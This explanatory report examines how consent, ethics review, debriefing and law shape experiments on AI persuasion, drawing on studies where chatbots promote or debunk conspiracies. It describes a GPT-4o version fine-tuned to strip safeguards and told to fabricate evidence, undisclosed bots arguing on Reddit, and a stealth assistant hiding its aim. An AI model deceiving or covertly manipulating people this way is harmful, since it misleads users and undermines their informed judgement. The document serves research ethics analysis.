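# How research ethics rules and debriefing limit what experiments can show about AI persuasion

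## Persuasion experiments and the duties owed to participants

A persuasion experiment randomly assigns people to a persuasive message or conversation, or to a comparison group, and measures how the groups differ in their beliefs, attitudes or actions. Social scientists have long run such experiments with speeches, leaflets and advertisements. They now also run them with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have found that a short conversation with a model can shift people's views on presidential candidates, vaccines, climate change and conspiracy theories.

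Because these experiments change what people believe, researchers normally have to get participants' consent beforehand, submit the plan to an ethics committee, and afterwards explain anything false or hidden. These duties also affect what evidence researchers can gather. A team can fairly easily get permission to test whether a chatbot talks people out of a false belief, but it is harder to get permission to test whether the chatbot can talk them into one, or whether it can persuade people who do not know that anyone is trying to.

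### The principles behind the duties

In the United States, researchers' duties to participants rest on the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979. Public anger over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease run its course, had pushed the government to regulate research on people. The report named three principles and drew a practical requirement from each.

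Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. The commission derived the requirement of informed consent from this principle. Beneficence means avoiding harm and, where some risk remains, securing the most benefit for the least harm, so researchers must weigh risks against benefits before they start. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, so it governs how researchers select participants.

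An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, judges whether a study on people may go ahead. Researchers are badly placed to make that judgement alone because, as Kimmel (2011) pointed out in *Deception in psychological research*, the person predicting a study's harm has an interest in a favourable answer. The US Public Health Service had already addressed this problem in 1966, when it told grant holders to have each project judged in advance by colleagues with no vested interest in it (policy document, NIH history archive).

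### One experiment, step by step

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on whether a chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. The first, with 1,092 American adults, illustrates the standard design.

The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology judged the work exempt, meaning that it fell in a low-risk category that does not require full board review. The Common Rule, the federal regulation published in the government's online code (eCFR) as *Protection of Human Subjects*, requires a review board to have at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

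**Recruitment.** Costello and colleagues used Cint, an online marketplace for survey-takers, to find people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing. The duty at this stage is fair selection. The Belmont commission warned against picking groups because they are easy to reach or manipulate, rather than because the research question calls for them. Costello and colleagues had a scientific reason for recruiting undecided people. Committed believers and sceptics differ in many ways, which would make it harder to compare persuasion for a theory with persuasion against it. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, also suggest protecting people known to be susceptible to misinformation, such as those in insecure work, by excluding them. This would remove from the data some of the people whom persuasive AI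 is most likely to affect.

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in a study while knowing what it involves and what its risks are. The Belmont Report gives it three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. Costello and colleagues warned participants on the consent form that information in the study might be inaccurate, and did not hide that the conversation partner was an AI. Listing the false claims in advance would spoil the test. The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information on three conditions: withholding it is necessary for the research, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers must still answer participants' direct questions truthfully.

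Withholding information can become deception. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* defines deception as giving people false information or intentionally misleading them about some key aspect of the research. Kimmel also counts deliberate omission, calling it passive deception. In *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods*, the social psychologist Herbert Kelman (1982) argued that deception wrongs people even when it does no identifiable harm, because it deprives them of facts that might have changed their decision to take part. A study that gives participants a general warning and then has a chatbot invent evidence comes close to authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand that they may be misled or not told everything.

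**First rating.** Each participant described the theory in their own words, read a one-sentence restatement of it, and rated its truth on a slider from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered strictly between 25 and 75. Beliefs are private, so the main duty is confidentiality, but asking about them also carries a small risk. Sen and colleagues describe an experiment by Clifford and Sullivan in which people who had answered 18 questions about conspiracies showed a 3 per cent increase in conspiracy belief. The effect mostly disappeared when the question offered an ordinary explanation alongside the conspiracy.

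The researchers then randomly assigned each person, with equal odds, to a chatbot that argued for the theory, which they called "bunking", or one that argued against it ("debunking"). Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference between them comes from the conversations. The researchers left out a no-persuasion group because earlier work with this design had found almost no change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

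Because random assignment determines who hears the falsehoods, researchers must be able to justify the worse of the two conversations for everyone who signs up. The usual standard is minimal risk, which means that harm or discomfort is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations and tests. The University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* is stricter for persuasion research than it first looks, because a minimal-risk project must neither cause nor try to cause a significant, long-term negative change in a participant's behaviour, including attitudes toward oneself and others.

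The chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to remove its safeguards. They instructed it to build the strongest possible case and allowed it to make up evidence. Participants could send up to ten messages and could stop at any point after their second. On average, the model wrote about 820 words and the participant about 120. In overt persuasion like this, where the conversation is devoted to changing the person's view on a set topic, researchers owe participants the right to withdraw at any time without penalty.

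Participants rated their belief a second time on the same slider. On average, belief had risen by 13.6 points among those who talked to the bunking chatbot and fallen by 12.1 points among those who talked to the debunking one.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert such changes into standard deviation (SD) effects. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. In this sample it was about 11.4 points before the conversation, and dividing the 13.6-point change by 11.4 gives an effect of 1.19 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who starts at the average and rises by that much ends up above about 88 per cent of the original group.

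The conversion needs care because the standard deviation depends on who took part. Costello and colleagues admitted only people who scored between 25 and 75, which narrowed the spread of scores. If they had admitted everyone and found a standard deviation of 30 points, the same 13.6-point rise would have been an effect of 0.45 SD, and the average person would have ended up above only about 67 per cent of the group.

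**Debriefing.** Debriefing means telling participants after a study what it was about and which parts were false or hidden. This gives them the information that researchers withheld, as respect for persons requires. Debriefing also serves beneficence. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) judge this by whether people leave a study worse off than they entered it, and they found that standard debriefings often fail that test for political misinformation. Costello and colleagues used a corrective debriefing, which also rebuts the specific false claims a participant has encountered. People in the bunking group first read that the AI may have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood. They then talked to a fresh copy of a model that had the whole transcript and instructions to refute each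 false claim, and rated their belief a third time. In the team's second experiment, one participant who suspected that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rated that belief at 49 initially, 99 after the persuasion and 10 after the correction.

Debriefing grew out of a mid-century dispute among psychologists over experiments that relied on lies. American professional ethics at the time tolerated deception as long as researchers "dehoaxed" people afterwards, and when W. Edgar Vinacke objected in 1954 to the treatment of deceived participants, few colleagues took up the issue. It became hard to avoid after Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale, between 1960 and 1964. Milgram told volunteers that they were helping with a study of learning, and had them deliver what they believed were electric shocks to a stranger. Critics charged, in Kimmel's summary,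 that Milgram had put participants under extreme stress, made future volunteers suspicious and damaged public trust in psychology. Milgram did hold dehoaxing sessions, but Gina Perry later found in the Yale archives that one cannot assume participants learned there that the shocks were fake, as Pacific Standard's *Electric Schlock* recounts. *Human use of human subjects* (Kelman, 1967) attacked the routine use of deception, but conceded, in a passage reproduced in the review *Deception in Experiments*, that many significant problems probably could not be investigated without it. As a compromise, psychologists kept deception as a method under ethics codes and review boards, and debriefing became a condition of using it.

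Commercial survey panels reward people for taking part, and researchers have a duty to keep the reward from buying consent. The Belmont commission called an excessive or improper reward undue influence, and Sen and colleagues recommend payment in proportion to time, effort and inconvenience. But the commission admitted that nobody can state precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins.

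### When success is the harm

A persuasion experiment succeeds by changing people's minds, so if the target view is false or harmful, the effect that the researchers hope to detect is itself the harm. In a drug trial, the harm that worries a review board is a side effect that the researchers hope not to see. The main finding of Costello and colleagues' first experiment was a 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief, which the experiment itself had induced in several hundred people who had come to answer a survey.

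Sen and colleagues base their ethical framework on a close medical parallel, the challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine or study a disease. The doctors use the lowest dose that works, watch the volunteers closely, treat them, and isolate them while they are infectious. Persuasion researchers can keep the conversation short and offer a corrective debriefing as treatment, but they have no real equivalent of isolation, since a persuaded participant can repeat the claim to friends. Costello and colleagues faced this limit in their fourth experiment, which tested whether the chatbot affected what people would post online. For ethical reasons, they did not let anyone publish conspiracy material. Participants wrote mock posts and said how likely they would be to share them, so the researchers measured intentions to share, although they would have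 preferred to observe actual sharing.

Researchers can reasonably argue that a brief conversation about a conspiracy theory is minimal risk, since people come across such theories in ordinary life. But this argument weakens as the expected effect grows, and a project expected to cause a large and lasting rise in a harmful attitude fails the University of Portland's test. Researchers can pass the test if they predict a small or quickly reversible rise, but then they learn only about persuasion of that kind.

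The Belmont commission held that beneficence also requires concern for the benefits society loses when research does not happen. Evidence on how AI misleads people could help protect many of them. Boards may therefore weigh the importance of the knowledge against the risk to participants. Under the Common Rule, however, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge among the risks. This excludes the fear that social research might give some groups tools for manipulating others. *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research* (Kelman, 1972) had separated that fear from worries about the treatment of participants.

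The effects researchers have measured under the conditions open to them may therefore differ from the effects AI systems can have on people's beliefs. Some of those conditions probably shrink the measured effect. A warning about inaccurate information, for instance, may put people on their guard. Others may inflate it, because participants had picked a theory they already half believed, had agreed to a conversation about it, and answered immediately afterwards. The effect also depends on whether the model follows its instructions. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, to promote conspiracies, it mostly argued against them and belief fell. That result is little evidence of how persuasive the same model would be if it complied. Nobody can calculate from a 13.6-point rise after one conversation how months of contact would affect someone who was never warned or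 corrected.

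## What ethics review rules permit and forbid

American ethics rules depend mostly on whether people agree to take part and how much risk they run, and hardly at all on what the researcher wants them to believe. MIT's committee judged the conspiracy experiments exempt. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports on a chatbot that argued against its users' opinions without telling them, and boards at Yale and Columbia deemed that study exempt too. The shortage of experiments on harmful AI persuasion is often attributed to ethics boards forbidding them, but the published record in the United States does not fit that explanation well.

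### The exemption for benign interventions

The Common Rule, as published in the eCFR in June 2026, lists eight categories of exempt research. A persuasion experiment fits most naturally in the category for "benign behavioral interventions" rather than the one for surveys, because a chatbot that tries to change someone's mind does more than ask questions.

To qualify, a study must enroll only adults, who must agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of information. Researchers may collect spoken or written answers, typed entries and recordings. They must protect privacy in one of three ways: record the data so that nobody can readily identify participants, collect only answers whose disclosure could not reasonably damage a participant's legal position, finances, job, education or reputation, or have a board check the confidentiality arrangements. The intervention must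 be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive. It must be unlikely to have significant lasting adverse effects, and the researcher must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing.

Deception about the nature or purposes of the research rules out this exemption unless participants have authorised it beforehand.

An exemption lifts nearly all of the Common Rule's requirements, including the long list of what a consent form must contain. Researchers running an exempt study also have no duty under the Common Rule to debrief participants.

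Words such as "brief" and "harmless" are open to interpretation. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services interpreted them and gave nine worked examples (HHS, 2017). The committee took "brief" to mean a few minutes to a few hours on a single day, although researchers may collect data for longer. It held that participants must know they are in a study but need not sign a full consent form, and it described debriefing as something to consider where appropriate. This interpretation is a recommendation, not law, but universities can adopt it as local guidance, and Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* repeats the committee's wording.

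### Three imagined studies

Suppose a university team pays 2,000 adults to spend fifteen minutes debating rent control with a chatbot. The participants know they are talking to an AI and that it will argue with them, and the team stores no names. This study meets every condition for exemption. It can probably stay exempt even if the team conceals that it is comparing two styles of argument. In one of the committee's examples, restaurant customers agree to fill in a survey and accept that they will learn some aspects of the research only at the end. The researchers then randomly vary whether the customers see a suggested service charge. The committee counted this as authorised deception, and a chatbot team could put a similar statement on its consent form. Changing the topic could affect the exemption more. If the team used the chatbot to try to convince believers that their religion was a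 fraud, it would have good reason to expect them to be offended.

A study might have a chatbot argue, with invented evidence, that the moon landings were staged. The deception clause concerns lies about the research, but these lies are about the moon landings. If the consent form discloses the AI and warns of false information, a board could find that the clause does not apply, or that participants have authorised the deception. The team will find it harder to show that the study is harmless and unlikely to do lasting damage, though it can point out that the conversation is short and that it will correct the falsehoods before anyone leaves.

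A sceptical board member could reply with another of the committee's examples. Students use a simulated dating app, and a researcher posing as a prospective date rejects them. The students have agreed to the study and know that the researchers are withholding something. The committee still refused the exemption, because the study aims to make students experience rejection and because many would react with shame or humiliation, even to the debriefing. The same objection applies to a conspiracy chatbot, because some participants will feel foolish when they learn that it persuaded them.

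A study that does not qualify for the exemption goes to the board. If the risk is minimal and the study falls within categories the department has listed, the chair or one experienced member can approve it alone, though only the full board can reject it. Otherwise, a majority of the members present must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. These criteria list no forbidden topics, and they do not bar research that carries more than minimal risk if the participants are adults who have given informed consent.

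A conspiracy study can run into legal trouble over consent. Researchers ordinarily have to explain a study's purposes to participants. A board may let them leave this out only if the study involves no more than minimal risk and meets the other conditions for a waiver. Even then, participants must receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A team that expects its chatbot to do more than minimal harm may therefore still run the study, but it must tell participants plainly what the study is for. This is probably the regulation's tightest limit on research into false beliefs, since a chatbot is likely to persuade fewer people of a hoax if they already know that this is its task.

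The third team releases undisclosed bots on a public forum to argue with its users. Researchers at the University of Zurich did this on Reddit in 2024, as Sen and colleagues recount. Users who reply become human subjects under the Common Rule, because the researchers are communicating with them to obtain data about them. The exemption for benign interventions does not apply, because the users have not agreed in advance to take part. The advisory committee drew the same conclusion about a study that films pedestrians while researchers alter the timing of a walk signal. The exemption for observing public behaviour does not apply either, because the bots take part in the discussions being observed.

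The team therefore needs a waiver of consent, which means a board's permission to study people without asking them first. The board has to find, and record, that the study meets five criteria:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. Forum users meet hostile and misleading arguments every day, which helps the team's case. A bot posing as a therapist to someone in distress would be much harder to defend.
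2. The team could not practicably do the research without the waiver. Announcing the bots would spoil the test, but a board may ask whether volunteers on a replica of the forum could answer the same question.
3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the team could not practicably do without the identifiers. Posts on an open forum may not count as private, in which case this criterion has no effect.
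4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare. Users can object that they have a right to know whether they are confiding in a person, and their objection is stronger if the forum's own rules forbid undisclosed bots.
5. Whenever appropriate, people will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

Sen and colleagues list only four criteria because they cite an older version of the regulation, which lacked the one on identifiable information.

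The Common Rule comes closest to compulsory debriefing in its requirement to inform people afterwards, but that requirement sets no deadline and does not oblige researchers to rebut specific falsehoods. Because it applies only "whenever appropriate", a board can also excuse a team from contacting people at all. The requirements on risk, rights and welfare are firmer. A board could plausibly approve bots that make accurate points about bus fares, but it would struggle to approve bots that spread a vaccine hoax among people who never agreed to be in a study, however useful the result.

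### Professional codes

Whatever a board decides, psychologists have further duties under the American Psychological Association (APA)'s *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Defiance College's *APA Ethics Guidelines* reproduces the code's standards on research.

Under these standards, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible. They may never deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, preferably when a participant finishes and at the latest when data collection ends, and then let participants withdraw their data.

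The standard on debriefing goes further than the Common Rule by requiring psychologists to take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They may delay or withhold information for scientific or humane reasons, but must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. So even if a conspiracy study is exempt under federal law, the psychologist who runs it has a professional duty to correct the false beliefs it created.

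The code, by contrast, adds little on consent for the forum study, because it allows psychologists to dispense with consent wherever law or institutional regulations permit. A board's waiver is therefore enough. The team would still have to explain the deception by the end of data collection, which would be difficult because it cannot trace everyone who read its bots' posts.

The American Psychological Association (APA) is revising its ethics code. Public comment closed in March 2025, and *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the current draft at APA's August 2026 convention. The present code binds APA members, but many researchers who run AI persuasion experiments are political scientists, economists or computer scientists.

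In 2020, the American Political Science Association adopted its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, which covers damage to political processes, a harm the Common Rule mostly leaves aside. Under this guidance, researchers should consider the wider social effects of a study. They generally should not compromise the integrity of a political process for research purposes without the consent of the people the research directly engages.

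A review board assesses a persuasion study's risks to individual participants, not its risk to an election. A covert chatbot study might pose only a trivial risk to each voter and still change the election's result. A study of a few thousand people spread over several large states is unlikely to do that, but one with the same number in a small town could decide who becomes mayor.

### Rules outside the United States

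Canada's system is much like the American one. Its Tri-Council Policy Statement, or TCPS 2, binds institutions that take money from the three federal research agencies. Lumen Learning, a publisher of online course texts, notes that the statement and the American psychologists' code both cover informed consent, deception and debriefing. Canadian boards can allow researchers to alter or omit prior consent, but only for minimal-risk studies. The statement then requires debriefing whenever it is possible, practicable and appropriate. Canadian boards would probably treat the imagined studies much as American boards would.

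The United Kingdom has no general statute requiring social scientists to seek ethics review. Universities and research funders require it instead, so a British committee's power over a persuasion study comes from the researcher's contract and grant conditions.

Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on human diseases and on the structure and function of the body. A study of political argument normally falls outside it, so ethics review is left to university committees. In the Reddit case, the committee at Zurich could advise the researchers but had no legal power to stop them. Sen and colleagues observe that review boards are far more common in North America than elsewhere. A covert study that would need a formal waiver at an American university may therefore receive only an advisory opinion in other countries.

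Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if two further conditions hold. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that talks people out of cancer treatment with invented evidence might meet these conditions, but one that only raises someone's belief in a moon-landing hoax for ten minutes probably does not.

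Article 2 of the Act excludes systems specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A persuasion chatbot that a university builds for research probably qualifies, but an ordinary commercial assistant that researchers have only given new instructions is a less clear case. A separate exclusion covers testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company could not rely on it to try out a manipulative assistant on the public before launch. The Act does provide for real-world trials of high-risk systems, which include systems meant to influence how people vote. Those trials normally need participants' informed consent, and the ban on manipulation still applies to them.

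European law is unlikely to stop a laboratory study of AI persuasion if the participants consent. It is a more serious obstacle to covert trials on the public, and unlike the Common Rule, it applies to companies regardless of who funds the work.

### Who the rules leave out

The Common Rule applies to research that a US federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It does not cover persuasion experiments that a company pays for itself, but state law can. Maryland, for instance, applies the federal standards to all research on people in the state, whoever pays for it.

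The rule also leaves out some persuasion experiments because it defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A political campaign that tests two chatbot scripts on voters, keeps the more effective one and does not share the results is arguably not doing research under this definition, even though it has run an experiment. The regulation also expressly excludes authorised operational activities in support of intelligence, defence and other national security missions, and no ethics board has authority over foreign influence operations.

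Companies can change what a chatbot argues for all its users without asking anyone's permission. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations on unrelated subjects, including baseball. A university team measuring the effect of such a change on unsuspecting users would have needed an ethics board to waive informed consent.

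AI laboratories therefore decide largely for themselves how to review persuasion tests on people. Outside review often comes through academic partners. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned the model without safeguards for the first conspiracy experiment, and the MIT committee's determination covered all four studies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has its own research assurance board, which approved a series of political persuasion experiments on nearly 77,000 British adults. Committees at Oxford and MIT also approved the experiments. A laboratory that works without a university has no comparable obligation to seek outside review or publish its findings.

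As a result, most of the public evidence comes from people who must follow the rules. A campaign or an intelligence service may have better data on covert persuasion than any university, and good reasons to keep it private.

### Law, board practice and restraint

The eight-week chatbot study shows how much depends on a board's judgement. The paper's ethics statement does not name the category of exemption. If the boards used the one for benign interventions, they departed from the advisory committee's reading of "brief". The committee considered a study in which nursing homes play music in patients' rooms every night for two weeks. It accepted that the music was harmless but concluded that the study did not qualify for the exemption. The boards might have reasoned that the persuasion took up only a sentence or two of a conversation, or they might have given the committee's reading little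 weight, as they were free to do.

The deception condition required a similar judgement. Velez and colleagues told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, but the disclosures they list do not include that the assistant would conceal its aim. It is debatable whether such a general warning is enough to make the deception authorised. Coefficient Giving, a private grant-maker, funded the study, so federal law may not have required a review. Yale and Columbia reviewed it anyway, which shows that universities can review studies the law does not require them to, while being more lenient than official guidance.

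Approvals like these show that boards sometimes allow research on harmful or hidden persuasion. They don't show how often boards refuse it, because proposals that are rejected, or that researchers abandon for fear of rejection, seldom lead to papers. Standards also vary between boards. The University of Portland defines minimal risk more strictly than the federal rules do, which would make a conspiracy study harder to approve there. University officials can block a study after a board approves it, but they cannot approve one that the board has rejected.

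Researchers chose some of the limits in the published studies themselves. The exemption did not require Costello and colleagues to rebut each false claim individually, but they explain that they did so because they had deliberately exposed people to potentially false claims. They went further beyond the regulation by using mock social media posts to avoid harm to strangers who might read a participant's conspiracy post. The Common Rule's approval criteria do not require a board to consider that harm, because they cover risks to subjects and those strangers would not be subjects.

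## How informed consent changes what is measured

Most persuasion experiments, exempt or not, measure an average effect on volunteers who know they are in a study. People who worry about AI persuasion are usually concerned with the average effect of the same conversation on everyone a persuader might target, including people who would never volunteer and don't know that anyone is trying to change their minds. The effect per conversation may differ between these two groups. How often such conversations happen is a separate question, and persuasion seldom comes up in ordinary chatbot use.

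### The consent gap

Let E(G, f, s) be the average change in belief that a conversation causes in group G. Set f to 1 if people have read a consent form, and so know that they are in a study that may mislead them, and to 0 if they have not. Set s to 1 if they know that the speaker is an AI, and to 0 if they take it for a person. C is the group of people who would consent, and T is all the targets. The experiment measures E(C, 1, 1), while the wanted quantity is E(T, 0, 0). The measured effect minus the wanted effect is the sum of three parts:

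- selection: E(C, 0, 0) − E(T, 0, 0)
- warning: E(C, 1, 0) − E(C, 0, 0)
- disclosure: E(C, 1, 1) − E(C, 1, 0)

A positive part inflates the measured effect and a negative one shrinks it. Calculating the warning and disclosure parts in the other order can change their sizes, though not the total, because a warning may matter more to people who know they are talking to a machine.

The selection part also depends on how many people refuse. If a share p of the targets would consent, it equals (1 − p) times the difference between the average effects on consenters and refusers.

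In a hypothetical example, 30 per cent of targets would consent to a study, and a covert conversation would move consenters by 10 points and refusers by 6. The average effect across all targets, which the researchers want to estimate, is then 7.2 points. Studying only consenters raises the estimate by 2.8 points, to 10. If the consent form lowers the effect by 4 points and knowing that the speaker is an AI raises it by 1, the measured effect is 7 points. This is close to the true average only because the errors happen to nearly cancel.

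Setting s to 0 suits a bot that poses as a person on a forum. Someone who uses an ordinary chatbot that has secret instructions already knows it is an AI, so the disclosure part of the gap is zero. The gap then comes only from selection and from what the consent form reveals.

### Who agrees to take part

Online participants volunteer twice, once when they join a survey panel and again when they accept a particular study. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories. Participants enrolled without knowing that the studies concerned conspiracy beliefs, and relatively few left once they learned it, so distaste for the topic probably kept few people away. The sample still differed from the American population. About 56 per cent had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36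 per cent of American adults aged 25 and over, and 45 per cent were Christian, compared with 62 per cent of adults. The researchers found no reliable differences in the chatbots' effect between demographic groups, which suggests that this kind of imbalance changes the results little.

Attitudes toward AI are more likely to cause problems. When the same team pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, conspiracy belief fell a further 2.1 points for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. It still fell by about 10.7 points among people with low trust. Costello and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where chatbots argued for conspiracy theories as well as against them. The gap between the two chatbots' effects was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, and frequent AI users changed their beliefs less in either direction.

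An advertisement for a study involving AI might well attract both people who trust AI and people who use it a lot, and the two groups would push the result in opposite directions. Familiarity could affect persuasion through knowledge of AI as well as habit. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a 15-minute exercise in which people played the part of a model in training made them less open to AI persuasion.

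If volunteers were half a standard deviation more trusting of AI than the average person in the target population, a study would overstate the gap between the two chatbots' effects by roughly 2.7 points, or about a tenth of the 25.7-point gap in the first conspiracy experiment. That error is tolerable, but the estimate accounts only for a trait that the researchers thought to measure. The participant counts in these studies start with people who had already volunteered, and nobody knows how a chatbot would have affected those who didn't.

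### What the consent form warns of

In *Forewarned and forearmed?* (2003), Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn statistically combined earlier experiments on warnings about persuasion in two meta-analyses. Orchinik and Rand (2026) cite that work for the principle that people resist more when they recognise that someone intends to persuade them. Their paper, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tests whether the principle holds for chatbots.

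Two experiments included 3,208 Americans in total. Participants rated their views on a political topic, talked for at least three exchanges with a model instructed to change those views, and rated them again. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned which way the model would argue.

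In the first experiment, on housing policy, the warning lowered the final score by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale that combined attitudes with a choice of charity. In the second, on fifteen political questions, the general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, which narrowly missed conventional statistical significance, and the specific warning reduced it by 3.5. Telling people the model's exact aim made no detectable difference beyond the general warning.

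Orchinik and Rand pooled both experiments and estimated that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 37 to 60 per cent). The absolute reduction was small, about 2 points when they pooled raw scores instead of percentages.

There are good reasons not to assume that an ordinary consent form has the same proportional effect. Orchinik and Rand themselves caution that warnings may work differently on factual beliefs than on contested political questions, and *Just the Facts* reports a direct test on conspiracy beliefs that found a much smaller effect. If the proportional effect were the same, researchers would have to nearly double their estimates to recover the effect on unwarned people, and the 13.6-point rise in conspiracy belief reported earlier would become about 26 points.

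In that test, Costello and colleagues told 132 participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 points among 333 people who had the standard conversation. The difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so a warning might still remove a quarter or a third of it. But the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97 per cent that the warned group kept at least half the standard effect, so a reduction as large as those in the political experiments is unlikely here.

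The content of a warning also matters. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Beforehand, one group saw only a waiting screen. A second read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to balance them. The other two groups read that the model's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and one of them saw a stronger version that added facts and a photograph linking the head of OpenAI to that party.

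Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger partisan warning it fell by 0.86 points, 28 per cent less, and with the milder one by 0.93. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, 34 per cent dropped it altogether without a warning, compared with 22 per cent with the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the even-handed notice did.

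In the experiments on promoting conspiracies, the consent form's caution about inaccurate information was closer to the even-handed notice than to a warning about motives or manipulation. Participants also read it some time before the conversation, among other formalities, whereas Orchinik and Rand placed their warning just before the chat. The consent form probably reduces persuasion by much less than half, but nobody has measured the effect. It is hard to estimate from existing data because everyone in a study normally reads the same form, and comparing the groups doesn't show whether the form dampened both groups' reactions.

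Warnings can also change who finishes a study. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 per cent of the unwarned group dropped out after random assignment, as did 10.3 per cent of those who read the general warning and 11.6 per cent of those who read the specific one. The differences were not statistically significant, and leaving out the specific warning barely changed the overall estimate. A blunter consent form could have a larger effect, because the people it alarms most would leave before anyone measured their response.

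### Who participants think is speaking

Consent normally includes telling people that they will talk to an AI. To measure the effect of telling them, researchers have to lie to some participants about who is speaking, so the evidence comes from experiments that put different labels on the same kind of machine-written replies.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o talk to 955 participants and argue against a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief that each one held. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points and the other beliefs by about 5, and the label made no detectable difference to either. In the expert group, 45 per cent later wrote about the speaker as if it were human, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and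 the rest wrote too little to tell. The result held when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. More people dropped out under the expert label (47.5 per cent against 42.7 per cent), but the result also held when the researchers treated everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded.

A similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories had a different result. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 554 British and American adults with negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also judged the supposed human more neutral. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that people feel less threatened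 by a machine. If their result carries over to covert persuasion, an experiment that discloses the AI would measure little more than half the effect of a bot posing as a person.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung that suggest the opposite. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, with what they believed was either a chatbot or another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. People argued less with the supposed chatbot, and it persuaded them more. In pilot studies, participants had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino's explanation is that people saw little point in arguing with something whose mind they could not change,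 and so resisted its case less. The published summary gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much telling participants they are talking to an AI would add to the persuasion a study measures.

Disclosure may therefore raise measured persuasion as well as lower it. The three results may differ partly because the AI replaced a different kind of human in each study. Tomaino's participants thought they were facing an equal whom they might persuade, and they had an incentive to argue. The supposed students and journalists in the vaccine experiment came across as neutral people practising a professional skill, which may have made participants less suspicious. An expert could fall somewhere between the two. The studies also differed in topic, from exercise to vaccines, and in date. Ballot and colleagues suggest that public attitudes toward chatbots had soured by the time they collected their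 data. On this reading, no single disclosure effect can be subtracted from a published estimate, because the direction of the effect depends on whether the covert persuader would pose as a friend, a stranger or a doctor.

Labeling a written message as AI-generated may affect people less than labeling a conversation partner as AI. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages* reports a study by Gallegos, Willer and others in which labels on messages did not stop people from believing them.

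### General wording and authorised deception

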